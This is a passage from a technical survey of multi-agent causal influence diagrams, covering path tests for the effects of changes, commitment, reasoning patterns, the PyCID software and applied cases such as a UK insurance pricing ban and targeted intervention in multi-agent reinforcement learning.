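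Checking whether the two sets differ is also unsatisfactory. Suppose the two friends who want to meet at a café or a station both see a weather forecast that doesn't directly affect their payoffs. In one equilibrium, they go to the café if the forecast is rain, for a payoff of 2 each, and to the station otherwise, for a payoff of 1 each. If the forecast is rain with probability p, each expects 1 + p. Changing p would therefore change the set of equilibrium payoffs, although the forecast matters only because the friends use it to coordinate.

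A more useful approach is to compare the best equilibria before and after the change, and then the worst. In the example of the two friends, neither changes. The best equilibrium gives each friend a payoff of 2, and in the worst each goes to the café with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of 2/3. Under a stricter criterion, similar to Mishra and colleagues' test for changes to a game, an agent's gain is guaranteed only if its worst equilibrium payoff after the change is higher than its best equilibrium payoff before.

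The table applies these criteria to two announced changes in the job market game. One makes every worker hard-working, and the other makes university harder for lazy workers, so that attending subtracts 6 from their payoff instead of 2.

| Change | Agent | Equilibrium payoffs before | Equilibrium payoffs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worker is hard-working | Worker | 7/2, 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| Every worker is hard-working | Firm | 1/2 | 3 |
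| University costs lazy workers 6 | Worker | 7/2, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 5 |
| University costs lazy workers 6 | Firm | 1/2 | 1/2, 3/2 |

The firm is guaranteed to gain if all workers are hard-working. The worker's worst payoff rises by 1/2, but the best stays the same.

Harder exams create a new equilibrium in which only hard workers attend university and the firm hires only graduates. Lazy workers no longer want to imitate hard workers, because a job is worth 5 to them and attending lowers their utility by 6. The firm gets 3/2 in this equilibrium, but the equilibrium in which nobody attends still exists and gives the firm only 1/2. The firm may therefore have a reason to lobby for harder exams, but it can't be sure it will benefit.

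The single-agent test would miss the firm's interest in the cost of university, just as it missed the incumbent's interest in the tax in the entry game.

### A candidate path test

The mechanised graph suggests a test that doesn't miss these effects. Let X be a chance or utility variable and Θ_X its mechanism variable. The proposed test is:

If the mechanised graph has no directed path from Θ_X to any of agent i's utility variables, an announced change to Θ_X does not change the set of agent i's equilibrium payoffs.

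Suppose first that each agent makes one decision. The proof has four steps:

1. Call Θ_X and everything downstream of it "affected", and everything else "unaffected". No arrow leads from an affected variable to an unaffected one, and all of agent i's utility variables are unaffected.
2. Take any equilibrium of the original game. Each unaffected decision rule is a best response, and everything that is relevant to it is also unaffected. It therefore remains a best response after the change, whatever the agents with affected rules do.
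3. Keep the unaffected rules, and find affected rules that are best responses to them and to each other. Together, these rules form an equilibrium of the changed game.
4. Agent i's expected utility depends only on unaffected variables, so it is the same in both equilibria. The argument also works in the other direction, starting from an equilibrium of the changed game. The two sets of payoffs are therefore equal.

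Under plain Nash equilibrium, the mechanised graph must include the arrows from both the observation condition and the payoff condition. Otherwise, step 2 could miss a change that makes a previously impossible observation possible.

Step 3 assumes that the rest of the game always has an equilibrium. This is true if each agent makes one decision, because the agents with affected rules then play a finite game in which no agent can forget anything. If agents make several decisions, we can apply the same argument with one node for each agent's whole policy, and sufficient recall guarantees that the equilibrium exists.

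Without such a guarantee, the test can fail. The earlier coin game, for example, has no equilibrium in behavioural policies. Suppose we add a switch that sets the game's stakes either to zero or to their usual level, and a spectator whose utility is always 1. No path leads from the switch to the spectator's utility, but the switch still changes the spectator's set of equilibrium payoffs. With zero stakes, every profile is an equilibrium, so the set contains only 1. With the usual stakes, there is no equilibrium, so the set is empty.

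In the entry game, the test correctly allows for the tax affecting the incumbent through the entrant's rule. The test can also rule out effects. If the government announces a subsidy for the incumbent, Θ_U₂ changes. The only arrow from Θ_U₂ leads to U₂, so the subsidy can't change the entrant's equilibrium payoff, and the entrant still enters and gets 1.

This result depends on the assumption that advertising affects neither firm's payoff. If it increased the incumbent's profit and reduced the entrant's, a change in the incumbent's payoffs could alter its advertising, and the graph would contain the path

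Θ_U₂ → incumbent's rule → advertising → U₁.

### Why completeness is harder

The path test is sound under the stated conditions, but it isn't complete. Suppose chance determines the colour of the applicant's form, and the official again doesn't care about it. The mechanised graph contains a path from the probabilities of the colours, through the colour and the official's decision, to the applicant's utility, but changing those probabilities never changes the set of equilibrium payoffs. If the official strictly prefers to approve or to reject, the decision is always the same. If the official is indifferent, any approval rate from 0 to 1 is possible, whatever the probabilities of the colours.

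Removing ignorable links before looking for paths, as the single-agent test does, would make the multi-agent test unsound. Suppose the robot learns about the food only through a sensor. The robot doesn't care about the food, so it can ignore the sensor. But if the sensor changes from useless to perfectly accurate, a new equilibrium appears in which the robot goes to the better restaurant and the star follows. The star's best equilibrium payoff rises from 1/2 to 1. Removing the link from the sensor to the robot's decision would leave no path from the sensor's accuracy to the star's utility.

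A complete test would therefore have to keep the sensor's link but remove the link from the colour to the official's decision, even though neither the robot nor the official needs the information. The two cases differ because the star can see what the robot does and cares about the food, whereas nobody makes a decision after the official.

Strategic behaviour also rules out the usual method for proving completeness, in which each variable on a path copies the one before it. If one of those variables is a rival's decision, the proof must include payoffs that give the rival a reason to copy. The graph limits which payoffs are possible, because a utility variable can depend only on its parents. If the agents' decision rules depend on each other in a cycle, giving one agent a reason to copy can change how all the others behave.

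In densely connected games, the path test rules out very little. The entry game and the job market game each have three parameter variables and two utility variables, so there are six possible effects of a parameter on an agent's payoff in each game. The table shows how many of these the test rules out in each graph.

| Game | Ruled out without arrows between mechanisms | Ruled out by the mechanised graph |
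|---|---|---|
| Entry game | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Job market game | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

In the job market game, the worker's and the firm's decision rules rely on each other, so a parameter relevant to one rule can also influence the other. More generally, if all the decision rules belong to one loop, any parameter relevant to one of them has a path to every utility variable that any of the decisions can affect.

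Paths can run in both directions even without a loop between decision rules. When one manufacturer chooses its output before the other, a change in the leader's costs can affect the follower through the leader's output. A change in the follower's costs can affect the leader because the leader anticipates the follower's reply.

Knowing the numerical payoffs can sometimes narrow down the possibilities. The algorithm for counterfactuals in Hammond et al. and Fox keeps the decision rules that the path test keeps, and also any group of rules whose set of best responses stays the same. For example, if the tax on entry rises from 2 to 3, the entrant's only best response is still to stay out, so neither its rule nor the incumbent's payoff changes, even though the graph contains a path. This takes more work than a purely graphical test because it requires solving part of the game.

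### Commitment as control over a rival

An agent can also change a game by publicly committing to a decision rule, which Mishra and colleagues represent as an intervention on that agent's decision rule variable. Commitment can give the agent control over a rival's decision even if the ordinary graph has no path from one decision to the other.

In the job market game, the firm decides after the worker, so there is no directed path from D₂ to D₁. The single-agent test therefore gives the firm no instrumental control incentive on education. But the mechanised graph contains the path

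Π₂ → Π₁ → D₁,

so the firm can influence who attends university by announcing how it will treat applicants.

Suppose the firm commits to hiring every graduate and hiring non-graduates with probability n. A hard worker gets 4 by attending and 5n by not attending, while a lazy worker gets 3 by attending and 5n by not attending. If n is between 3/5 and 4/5, only hard workers attend. The firm then gets 3 from each hard worker and expects −2n from each lazy one, for an average of

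(3 − 2n)/2.

The firm's payoff is highest when n is as low as possible. At n = 3/5 the firm gets 9/10, compared with 1/2 in every equilibrium without commitment. Lazy workers are indifferent at exactly 3/5, but if the firm sets n slightly higher, they prefer to stay away and the firm still gets almost 9/10.

No other commitment gives the firm more. If it hires graduates with probability g, lazy workers stay away only if the gap g − n is at most 2/5. For a given g, the firm's best payoff when only hard workers attend is g − 1/10, which is highest at g = 1. If everyone attends or nobody does, the firm gets at most 1/2.

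The commitment has to be binding because, once only hard workers attend university, every non-graduate is lazy and the firm would rather reject them all and get 3/2. If workers expected this, lazy ones would attend too. The firm benefits from promising to hire some non-graduates because the promise keeps lazy workers from imitating hard ones.

The worker can also benefit from commitment. By publicly committing never to attend university, the worker ensures that the firm hires everyone, and gets a payoff of 5. The worker already gets 5 in an equilibrium of the original game, so this commitment only selects an equilibrium, whereas the firm's commitment gives it a payoff that it can't get in any equilibrium of that game.

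We can separate what a leader gains by influencing its rival from what it gives up by keeping its commitment. In the earlier example from Mishra and colleagues, committing to bottom raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3. The leader would get 4 if it could play top against the follower's new reply, so influencing the follower adds 2 to its payoff and keeping the commitment subtracts 1. Mishra and colleagues point out that the follower's payoff also rises, from 1 to 2.

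The result also depends on how likely the follower is to learn of the commitment. Suppose it does so with probability v and otherwise plays left as before. The leader then expects

3v + (1 − v) = 1 + 2v,

so committing to bottom is worthwhile only if v is above 1/2. Mishra and colleagues' framework also covers partially visible commitments.

Commitment can't help agent i if each agent makes one decision and the mechanised graph has no arrow from agent i's decision rule to any other agent's rule. The others' best responses then don't depend on what agent i commits to. Whatever equilibrium follows a commitment, agent i could do at least as well without committing, by playing a best response to the others' policies in that equilibrium.

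Whether this condition holds depends on the equilibrium concept. For the two manufacturers, it holds under s-relevance but not under plain best response. Under subgame perfection, the leader therefore gains nothing by committing in advance, because the follower will already give its best reply. Under plain Nash equilibrium, commitment can help by removing an empty threat. If the follower threatens to produce 4 whatever the leader does, the leader can raise its profit from 16 to 18 by publicly committing to produce 6, because the follower is then certain to observe that output and must give its best reply.

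One could instead model the commitment as an extra decision that the follower observes, which is natural if the agent can sign a contract or publish a policy as one of its moves. The single-agent test would then allow an instrumental control incentive. But the mechanised graph can show which agents might benefit from commitment before anyone adds such a move to the game.

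## Reasoning patterns: why an agent cares about a decision in a game

Incentive criteria determine whether an agent would want to observe, respond to or control a given variable. Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, started instead from the decision and asked when an agent cares which action it picks. They identified four routes through a MAID that can make the choice matter and called them reasoning patterns. Antos and Pfeffer (2008), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, gave an algorithm for finding these patterns.

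A decision is motivated if, with all other decision rules fixed, two actions give the agent different expected utilities after some observation. For example, an official's decision to approve or reject a form is unmotivated if the official gets the same payoff either way.

### The four patterns

Let D be a decision by agent A, and U one of A's utility variables. D has a **direct effect** if a directed path runs from D to U without passing through another decision. In the job market game, going to university lowers the worker's payoff whatever the firm does, so D₁ → U₁ is a direct effect.

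In the other three patterns, D affects U through a second decision N, usually made by another agent B with utility variable U′. All three require a directed path from D to N with no decision in between, and a directed path from N to U. Any further decision on the path to U must have a pattern of its own, because otherwise the agent who makes it has no reason to pass the effect on. The patterns differ in why B would respond to D.

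In **manipulation**, D changes B's payoffs through a directed path from D to U′ that avoids N. For example, the leading manufacturer's output lowers the price at which the follower sells. If the leader raises its output from 4 to 6 and the follower keeps producing 4, the leader's profit falls from 16 to 12. But the follower's best reply is to cut its output to 3, which raises the leader's profit to 18. The direct effect of the increase on the leader's profit is −4, and the manipulation adds 6.

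In **signalling**, D tells B something about a variable C that B cares about. This takes two more paths:

- a path that leaves D against the direction of an arrow, passes through C and reaches U′, and that B's other observations don't block;
- a path from C to U that avoids D and that A's other observations don't block.

The path to U′ makes D informative to B, and the path to U gives A a reason to act differently for different values of C. In the job market game, these paths are D₁ ← T → U₂ and T → U₁. If the firm could see temperament, T would block the path to U₂, and the worker would have nothing to signal. Antos and Pfeffer's printed procedure starts the path to U′ at C instead of D, so it would miss the job market game.

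In **revealing or denying**, A controls how much B learns about C, which A may not know either. A path leaves D in the direction of the arrows, meets an opposing arrow at a collider that B observes, and continues to U′. Suppose the seller of a used car doesn't know its condition but can let a mechanic inspect it. The buyer sees the mechanic's report, which is blank if there was no inspection:

inspection → report ← condition → buyer's utility.

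The buyer gains 1 by buying a good car and loses 2 by buying a bad one, while the seller only wants to sell. If the car is good with probability 3/4, a buyer without a report expects to gain 3/4 − 2/4 = 1/4 and buys, so the seller should refuse the inspection. If the probability is 1/2, the buyer won't buy without a report, so the seller should allow the inspection, which leads to a sale half the time.

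We can see from d-separation why there are no other patterns. B has a reason to respond to D only if an open path connects D to U′, given what else B knows. If the path leaves D against an arrow, the pattern is signalling. If it leaves along an arrow, the pattern is manipulation when the path follows the arrows all the way to U′, and revealing or denying when it reaches a collider first.

### The completeness theorem and its restriction

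Pfeffer and Gal proved that every motivated decision has at least one of the four patterns if all agents play well-distinguishing strategies. In such a strategy, an agent acts differently after two observations only if the difference between them matters to its decision. They also proved that if a decision has one of the patterns, some choice of probabilities and payoffs makes the agent care about it.

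Antos and Pfeffer call the list complete because it covers every motivated decision. For the incentive tests, this property is called soundness, and "completeness" means the converse.

The earlier example of the applicant who submits a form on blue or white paper shows why the theorem needs its restriction to well-distinguishing policies. If the indifferent official approves only blue forms, the applicant's choice of paper determines whether the form is approved, so the choice is motivated. But it fits no reasoning pattern, because it affects the applicant's utility only through the official's decision, and the colour neither affects the official's payoff nor gives any information about it. The official's policy isn't well-distinguishing because it treats the two colours differently for no reason.

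Pfeffer and Gal showed that every game has a Nash equilibrium in well-distinguishing strategies. This result holds only if relevance depends on the graph, not on the payoffs in a particular equilibrium. In the earlier guessing game, player 1 gains nothing in equilibrium by using the card, yet player 1's guess depends on the card in every equilibrium. The card is relevant because the graph has an arrow from it to player 1's utility.

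The restriction rules out some equilibria. For instance, if the firm can see temperament, it can no longer threaten to reject hard workers who have no degree, because education gives it no further information about its payoff. Antos and Pfeffer think the restriction is reasonable for computational agents but aren't sure that people ignore irrelevant signals.

### Finding the patterns and simplifying the game

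The algorithm begins by assuming that every decision has a pattern. It then alternates between two phases:

1. It searches the graph for patterns at each decision. If a decision has none, the algorithm replaces it with a chance variable that picks every action with equal probability, and deletes the links into it. It then searches again, because patterns at other decisions may have depended on this one.
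2. It removes information links that agents can ignore, using Milch and Koller's method.

The algorithm stops when neither phase changes anything. Deleting arrows never creates a new pattern, so the order of the deletions doesn't affect the result. Antos and Pfeffer proved that any equilibrium of the smaller game becomes an equilibrium of the original game when the agents choose at random at the eliminated decisions.

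For a graph with D decisions, N variables and E arrows, the running time is at most proportional to D²N²E. The search for signalling takes the longest because it has to check whether many paths are blocked. The usual methods of finding an equilibrium can take exponential time, so running the algorithm first adds little time by comparison.

*Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) illustrates the simplification with a game between a teller, a rival and a guesser. A card is high, medium or low with equal probability, and only the teller and the rival see it. The teller reports the card to the guesser, truthfully or not, and the rival also names a card. The guesser hears both and then guesses the card.

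- The guesser gets 30 for a correct guess.
- The teller gets 10, 5 or 1 if the guess is high, medium or low, whatever the card is.
- The rival gets 30 for naming a different card from the one the guesser names.

The game tree has 3⁴ = 81 endpoints. The card affects neither the teller's payoff nor the rival's, so the algorithm removes all four information links. The teller's decision then has no reasoning pattern, and two trees of nine endpoints each remain. With ten rivals, the original tree would have about 1.6 million endpoints, and the algorithm would reduce it to 11 trees of nine endpoints each.

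Simplifying the game can also lose equilibria. In Antos and Pfeffer's example, the teller always says "high", the guesser believes it and the rival names another card. The guesser can still guess high every time in the smaller game, with the same payoffs for everyone, so this isn't a real loss.

A more serious loss occurs in the same game. Suppose the teller says "medium" when the card is medium and "high" otherwise. After "medium", the guesser guesses medium and the teller gets 5. After "high", the card is equally likely to be high or low, so the guesser is willing to guess high with probability 4/9 and low with probability 5/9. The teller again expects 5 and has no reason to lie. The rival can always name a card that the guesser won't, so this is an equilibrium.

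The guesser is now right two-thirds of the time and has an expected payoff of 20, compared with a third of the time and 10 in every equilibrium of the smaller game. The restriction excludes the better equilibrium because in it the teller distinguishes between cards even though they don't affect the teller's payoff.

The algorithm also doesn't use the numbers in the game, so it can keep patterns that have no effect. For example, if an agent's best action is the same whatever it knows, its action can't signal anything. Antos and Pfeffer add that rational agents in zero-sum games have no reason to signal. An agent may still reveal information as a side effect of using it. In Ponssard's product launch, where one firm can gain only at the other's expense, the leader's price reveals part of what the market study found.

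### Listing the reasons for a decision

The algorithm can list all the reasoning patterns for a decision instead of stopping at the first one it finds. Antos and Pfeffer did this for a game in which an employer offers a price for a task, sees how well the worker does it and then makes a second offer. The worker may be good or bad, and the employer keeps track of the worker's reputation.

One easily anticipated result was that a bad worker can work hard at first to get a better second offer. Others were less obvious. Workers can infer from the employer's first offer how good their reputation is, and so whether it is worth protecting. The employer can also learn more from a moderate first offer than from a generous one, since even a bad worker might work hard for a very high price.

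Antos and Pfeffer (2011), in *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*, extended the patterns to games whose players disagree about the game itself. In their example, an intelligence agency may contain two members who are working against it. Antos and Pfeffer suggest suspecting members whose decisions involve manipulation, signalling, or revealing and denying. An analyst can check for these patterns without knowing exact payoffs or computing equilibria. The patterns identify members who are in a position to mislead the agency, whether or not they want to.

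### A test with human players

In *Using Reasoning Patterns to Help Humans Solve Complex Games*, Antos and Pfeffer tested whether the patterns could help people play a game that is hard to solve. A principal and an agent each received five coloured chips, which the other couldn't see. The principal could give chips to the agent, who could spend chips to move across a 5 × 5 board towards a goal. The principal gained from keeping chips and from the agent getting close to the goal. The agent was equally likely to care only about reaching the goal (a goal-lover) or only about keeping chips (a chip-lover), and the principal didn't know which. After each round, the same pair played again with probability 90%.

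The algorithm found five patterns:

- direct effects for the principal;
- direct effects for the agent;
- manipulation by the principal, whose chips let a goal-lover get further;
- signalling by the agent, whose moves were evidence of its type;
- revealing by the principal, who could use a transfer to learn the agent's type for the next round.

In the last of these, A and B are the same person, and revealing amounts to gathering information.

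Players with access to advice could ask about a specific transfer or move. The program estimated how many points that choice would bring through each relevant reasoning pattern, but didn't recommend an action. It assumed that players thought only about the current round and were more likely to choose better actions, but didn't always choose the best one.

Half of the 18 subjects had access to the advice. Antos and Pfeffer divided each player's score by the average for the same role. The group with advice averaged 1.19 and the group without it 0.87, a 37% difference that was significant at the 1% level.

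The unnormalised averages are less uniform:

| Role | Both players had advice | Only this player had it | Only the opponent had it | Neither had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | 297.5 | 605 | 297.5 | 295 |
| Goal-lover | 20.5 | 60.5 | 140 | 60 |
| Chip-lover | 130 | 150 | 100 | 130 |

Antos and Pfeffer conclude that a player is always better off with the advice, but the table doesn't support this for every role. Principals with advice did about twice as well against agents without it, but no better against agents who also had it. Goal-lovers facing a principal with advice did much worse if they had advice too. There were so few subjects that each average is based on little data.

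The experiment also can't show how much of the gain came from the patterns. The program displayed the current probability that the agent was a goal-lover, which could have helped principals even without the rest of the advice. A comparison group that received only this probability would have separated the two effects.

### How patterns differ from incentives

*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes reasoning patterns as a concept related to incentives. The two overlap because every pattern contains a directed path from the decision to the agent's own utility, and the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive also requires such a path. If the path runs through a rival's decision, the test allows for an incentive to influence the rival.

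However, the single-agent test takes the rival's response as given, while the patterns require the rival to have a reason for it. For example, the applicant's choice of coloured paper passes the single-agent test but fits none of the patterns.

In the job market game, the worker's influence on hiring depends on the path D₁ ← T → U₂, which ends in the firm's utility. A single-agent analysis of the worker does not consider that utility. If the firm starts to observe temperament (T), the path D₁ → D₂ → U₁ remains, so the single-agent test still allows for the worker to have an incentive to influence hiring through education. But the signalling pattern disappears, which correctly indicates that the firm no longer has a reason to look at education.

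Reasoning patterns describe only the decisions already in a game, so they don't directly show the effects of changing it. In the entry game, no pattern represents the incumbent's gain from the tax, because that gain doesn't pass through any of the incumbent's decisions. The patterns also don't show that player 1 loses by openly seeing the card in the guessing game. In the job market game, the firm's hiring decision has only a direct effect, because the worker has already acted, but the firm can still gain by committing to a hiring policy in advance. An analyst could find that benefit with reasoning patterns only by adding the commitment to the game as an earlier decision.

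The patterns are also the same in every equilibrium, unlike the equilibrium versions of response and instrumental control incentives. In the job market game, the worker's decision has a signalling pattern in all three families of equilibria, but the firm can infer something about temperament from a degree in only one of them.

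## Software and applied cases

PyCID, the Python library that Fox and colleagues released in 2021, implements much of the theory so far. For one agent with one decision, it finds the optimal policy and runs the graphical tests for all four incentives. It can also calculate the numerical value of information once the user supplies probabilities and payoffs.

In models with several agents, PyCID finds Nash and subgame perfect equilibria, draws relevance graphs, lists reasoning patterns and computes the effects of interventions. It can also generate random MAIDs, a quick way to look for counterexamples to a proposed criterion. It had no tests for incentives in games. Fox and colleagues listed these as a future extension, along with incentives for agents that make several decisions.

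The library's graphical functions don't use the payoffs. In its prisoner's dilemma demonstration, the relevance graph has arrows in both directions between the prisoners' decisions. Fox and colleagues take this to mean that each prisoner would be better off knowing the other's policy. But with the payoffs they use, defecting is best whatever the other prisoner does, so neither needs to know the other's policy.

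### Analysing an incentive by solving the game twice

Without a multi-agent test, an analyst can still measure an incentive by comparing equilibria:

1. Encode the game, with its probabilities and payoffs.
2. Choose an equilibrium concept, find all the equilibria and record each agent's expected payoff in each one.
3. Change one information link, one probability or payoff table, or one decision rule.
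4. Solve the new game. If the other agents won't know about the change, keep their old policies and re-optimise only the agent in question.
5. Compare the two sets of payoffs, best with best and worst with worst, and check whether the sign of the difference depends on the choice of equilibria.

In another of PyCID's demonstrations, two taxis each stop at an expensive or a cheap hotel. Guests at the expensive hotel tip better, but taxis that stop at the same hotel compete for passengers. Taxi 1's payoff is listed first.

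| Taxi 1 | Taxi 2 at expensive hotel | Taxi 2 at cheap hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive hotel | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |
| Cheap hotel | 3, 5 | 1, 1 |

In the original game, taxi 2 sees where taxi 1 stops. To find the value of this observation, we remove the information link and solve again. The taxis then choose simultaneously, and there are three equilibria. In two of them the taxis stop at different hotels, and in the third each picks the expensive hotel with probability 4/5.

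| Game | Taxi 1's equilibrium payoffs | Taxi 2's equilibrium payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi 2 sees nothing | 2.6, 3, 5 | 2.6, 3, 5 |
| Taxi 2 sees taxi 1, subgame perfect | 5 | 3 |
| Taxi 2 sees taxi 1, plain Nash | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |

Under subgame perfection, letting taxi 2 observe taxi 1 changes taxi 2's payoff by +0.4, 0 or −2, depending on which equilibrium they would play without the observation. Taxi 2's worst equilibrium payoff rises and its best falls. Being observed never lowers taxi 1's payoff. If the taxis were randomising and taxi 2 could observe taxi 1 secretly, taxi 2 would gain 0.8, twice its gain from observing openly.

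The answer also depends on finding every equilibrium. A search restricted to policies without randomisation would miss the payoff of 2.6, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that taxi 2 can't gain from the observation. According to Fox, by 2024 PyCID was guaranteed to find all subgame perfect equilibria without randomisation in any MAID. It was guaranteed to find all Nash equilibria only if the smallest proper subgame had at most two agents. Otherwise it was guaranteed to find at least one, which isn't enough for step 5. Even a two-agent game can have infinitely many equilibria, as the job market game does, so the analyst has to describe families of them.

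### How much time the graph saves

PyCID solves a MAID one subgame at a time, smallest first, using a modified version of Koller and Milch's algorithm. If several decisions in a subgame depend on each other, it converts that part of the game to a tree and passes it to a standard solver. The tree needs to branch only on the decisions not yet solved and what the agents observe when making them. Hammond and colleagues conclude that this never takes longer than solving a tree of the whole game, and is often exponentially faster.

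Fox reports a timing experiment on games with one to nine agents, who choose heads or tails at the same time. The first agent gets 1 if everyone chooses heads and 0 otherwise. The others play matching pennies in pairs, where one partner wins if their coins match and the other wins if they don't. Averaged over seven runs, finding an equilibrium with nine agents took about a thousand times as long with the game tree as with the MAID.

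This family of games suits MAIDs well because the payoffs in each pair depend only on that pair's choices, which makes each pair a subgame with four outcomes. With nine agents, the program solves four of these small games and then one decision for the first agent, whose payoff depends on everyone's choices. The game tree puts all nine choices in sequence, giving 2⁹ = 512 endpoints, and has no proper subgames because no agent sees any earlier choice.

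The job market game is at the other extreme because its only subgame is the whole game. Fox expects the solving times to be comparable in such cases. The experiment therefore shows how much time can be saved when a game splits into independent parts, but not how much time would be saved in a typical game.

### How hard the problems are in general

Fox also proved how hard several problems about MAIDs are in the worst case. The difficulty depends mostly on the number of decisions an agent makes and on the graph's treewidth, which measures how far the graph is from being a tree. Computing the expected utility of a given policy profile is easy when treewidth is small but hard in general, even though the profile already fixes every decision.

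- **Can an agent do better than a given payoff, if everyone else's policy is fixed?** This is NP-complete when treewidth is bounded, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Without that bound, it is harder still (NP^PP-complete), because even checking a proposed policy requires a difficult probability calculation.
- **Is a given profile a Nash equilibrium?** This is coNP-complete with bounded treewidth and coNP^PP-complete without it. A profitable deviation would prove that the answer is no, but the analyst may have to search a huge number of policies to find one.
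- **Is there any equilibrium in behavioural policies?** This is NEXPTIME-hard, even without chance variables. If all agents have sufficient recall, the answer is always yes.

Finding an equilibrium in mixed policies is PPAD-hard, as it already is for games written as payoff tables. No known algorithm solves such problems efficiently in every case.

The first result also applies to the single-agent shortcut, so holding the rivals' policies fixed doesn't make a large problem easy. Finding a best response becomes tractable when treewidth is small and the agent makes only a few decisions, each with few observations. D-separation and path tests are fast on any graph, so it makes sense to run these tests first and solve the game twice only for effects they can't rule out.

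### Home insurance prices

The earlier insurance example is a case study of a real policy proposal. UK home insurers offered low prices to attract new customers and raised them at renewal. The Financial Conduct Authority, the regulator, proposed banning insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. It expected fewer customers to switch, renewal prices to fall, prices for switchers to rise, and customers to be better off on average.

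The causal game has two firms and one customer, who already has a policy with one of them. Both firms know which one that is, and they set their prices simultaneously. The customer then renews, switches or leaves the market. Most of the numbers come from market data for 2013–18:

- A policy costs a firm £206 to provide and is worth £296 to the customer.
- 72% of customers are savvy and can switch at a cost of £38. The other 28% are inert and never switch.
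- The first firm has 60% of the customers, which is an assumption.

The firms can't tell savvy customers from inert ones. The ban is a pre-policy intervention that removes the information link from the customer's current insurer to each firm's price. The case study assumes that the agents play a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium without randomisation. It gives these results:

| Rules | Price for new customers | Renewal price | Average customer welfare |
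|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | £206 | £244 | £52 |
| Ban | £250 for those who switch | £288 at firm 1, £250 at firm 2 | About £23 |
| Ban and no switching costs | £224 | £224 | £72 |

Without the ban, competition pushes the price for new customers down to cost. A firm can charge its existing customers £38 more before the savvy ones leave, so the renewal price is £244. Under the ban, a firm that wants new customers also has to cut the price for its existing ones, many of whom would have stayed anyway. Both renewal prices therefore rise, which the FCA did not expect.

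However, the prices under the ban are not an equilibrium. At £288 and £250, firm 1's savvy customers are indifferent between staying and paying £38 to switch. If they switch, firm 1 can keep them all by charging £287, which raises its profit from about £14 to £49 per customer in the market. If they stay, firm 2 can charge £296 without losing anyone, which raises its profit from about £18 to £36. No other pair of fixed prices is an equilibrium either, because one firm can always gain by undercutting the other or raising its price, so the firms have to randomise their prices.

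We can still bound customer welfare. Neither firm will set a price so low that, even if it won every savvy customer, it would earn less than it could safely earn at a higher price. Repeating this argument rules out prices below £258 for firm 1 and £249 for firm 2. Firm 1 can then safely charge £286 and firm 2 £295, for profits of 0.6 × 80 = £48 and 0.4 × 89 = £35.60. A sale creates at most £90 of value, so customers get less than £7 on average. The ban alone hurts them even more than the case study found.

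The same problem affects the last row. At £224 each, either firm could attract all the savvy customers by charging £223. If inert customers still never switch, the firms randomise between about £223 and £296, and average customer welfare is about £61. That is still more than the £52 customers get without the ban, but the gain is £9 instead of £20.

The case study also reports that the ban reduces switching from 36% to 21.6% of customers. These figures give equal weight to every way indifferent customers might behave. But without the ban, a firm whose savvy customers were about to leave at £244 would charge £243 and keep them. So nobody switches in equilibrium, and the ban can't reduce switching in this model.

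The real market had many more firms, with different costs and products, and customers returned year after year. The case study describes its model as highly simplified. The model still illustrates why the rivals' reactions matter. The firms' old policies set two prices, so if the firms kept those policies, there would be no way to work out a single price under the ban.

### Steering a team through one agent

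*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses MAIDs to design a training method that guides only one agent in a team. Agents that learn by trial and error may settle on a poor equilibrium, and guiding every agent can be impractical.

One of the paper's examples has two logistics companies that share a warehouse.

| Company A | B saves space | B prioritises speed |
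|---|---|---|
| Saves space | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
| Prioritises speed | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

The game has one equilibrium in which both companies save space and another in which both prioritise speed. If A gets a bonus of slightly more than 2 for saving space, that becomes A's best choice whatever B does, and B's best reply is to save space too. The bonus removes the worse equilibrium without directly changing B's incentives. B has to learn about A's new policy, though. If B continues to prioritise speed, it gets 6 while A gets only 3 plus the bonus.

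In the general method, the designer adds a new parent to the targeted agent's decision. A small neural network, trained together with the agents, uses this parent to pass on guidance about a secondary goal. The agent also gets extra reward for pursuing that goal. An accompanying theorem shows that, under certain mathematical conditions, some guidance maximises the probability of the desired outcome. It doesn't guarantee an improvement, since the best guidance may be to do nothing.

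The paper tests the method in two simulated environments:

- In a navigation task, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. The targeted agent gets extra reward for approaching a particular landmark.
- Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only a few hints. In the two-player version used here, the targeted agent gets extra reward for following a human convention, such as warning a partner who holds a five, because there is only one five of each colour.

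The experiments compared the method with standard learning algorithms, the extra reward alone, and guidance for every agent. Each result averages five training runs. With guidance for one agent, algorithms that train agents independently did about as well as those that train the team centrally, and sometimes did better in Hanabi. The extra reward alone achieved the secondary goal, but the team did worse at its main task. Guiding every agent gave similar results on the main task but often failed to achieve the secondary goal.

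The method also outperformed two existing algorithms that reward all agents for useful behaviour. Those algorithms had no information about the landmark or the convention, so some of the advantage may come from the human knowledge built into the secondary goal.

The paper uses relevance graphs to explain why independent learning improves. Without guidance, the agents' decision rules depend on each other in a loop, so each agent tries to adapt to others that are also changing. With guidance for one agent, the paper's graphs have no loop. But in the experiments, all agents still share the reward for the main task. In the navigation task they also move simultaneously, so by Koller and Milch's test each agent's rule remains relevant to the others. Adding a parent to one decision doesn't remove that loop, so the loop's absence from the paper's graphs doesn't explain the improvement in this case.

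In Hanabi, the evidence indicates that the targeted agent followed the convention consistently, but the results do not show that the agents reached the preferred Nash equilibrium. Establishing that would also require checking that neither player could gain by changing its policy. The method also assumes that the designer knows the structure of the MAID, and the experimenters chose the targeted agent by hand.

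### Blame, intention and deception

Causal games can also represent judgements about what agents have done. One definition measures blame by how much an action raised the probability of a bad outcome, and reduces it if the alternative would have given the agent a lower expected payoff. In the warehouse robot game, suppose robot 1 moves quickly and robot 2 patrols only after a quick move. Moving quickly raises the probability of a breakage from 0 to 1/3. Robot 1's expected payoff is 2 whether it moves quickly or slowly, so its degree of blame is the full 1/3.

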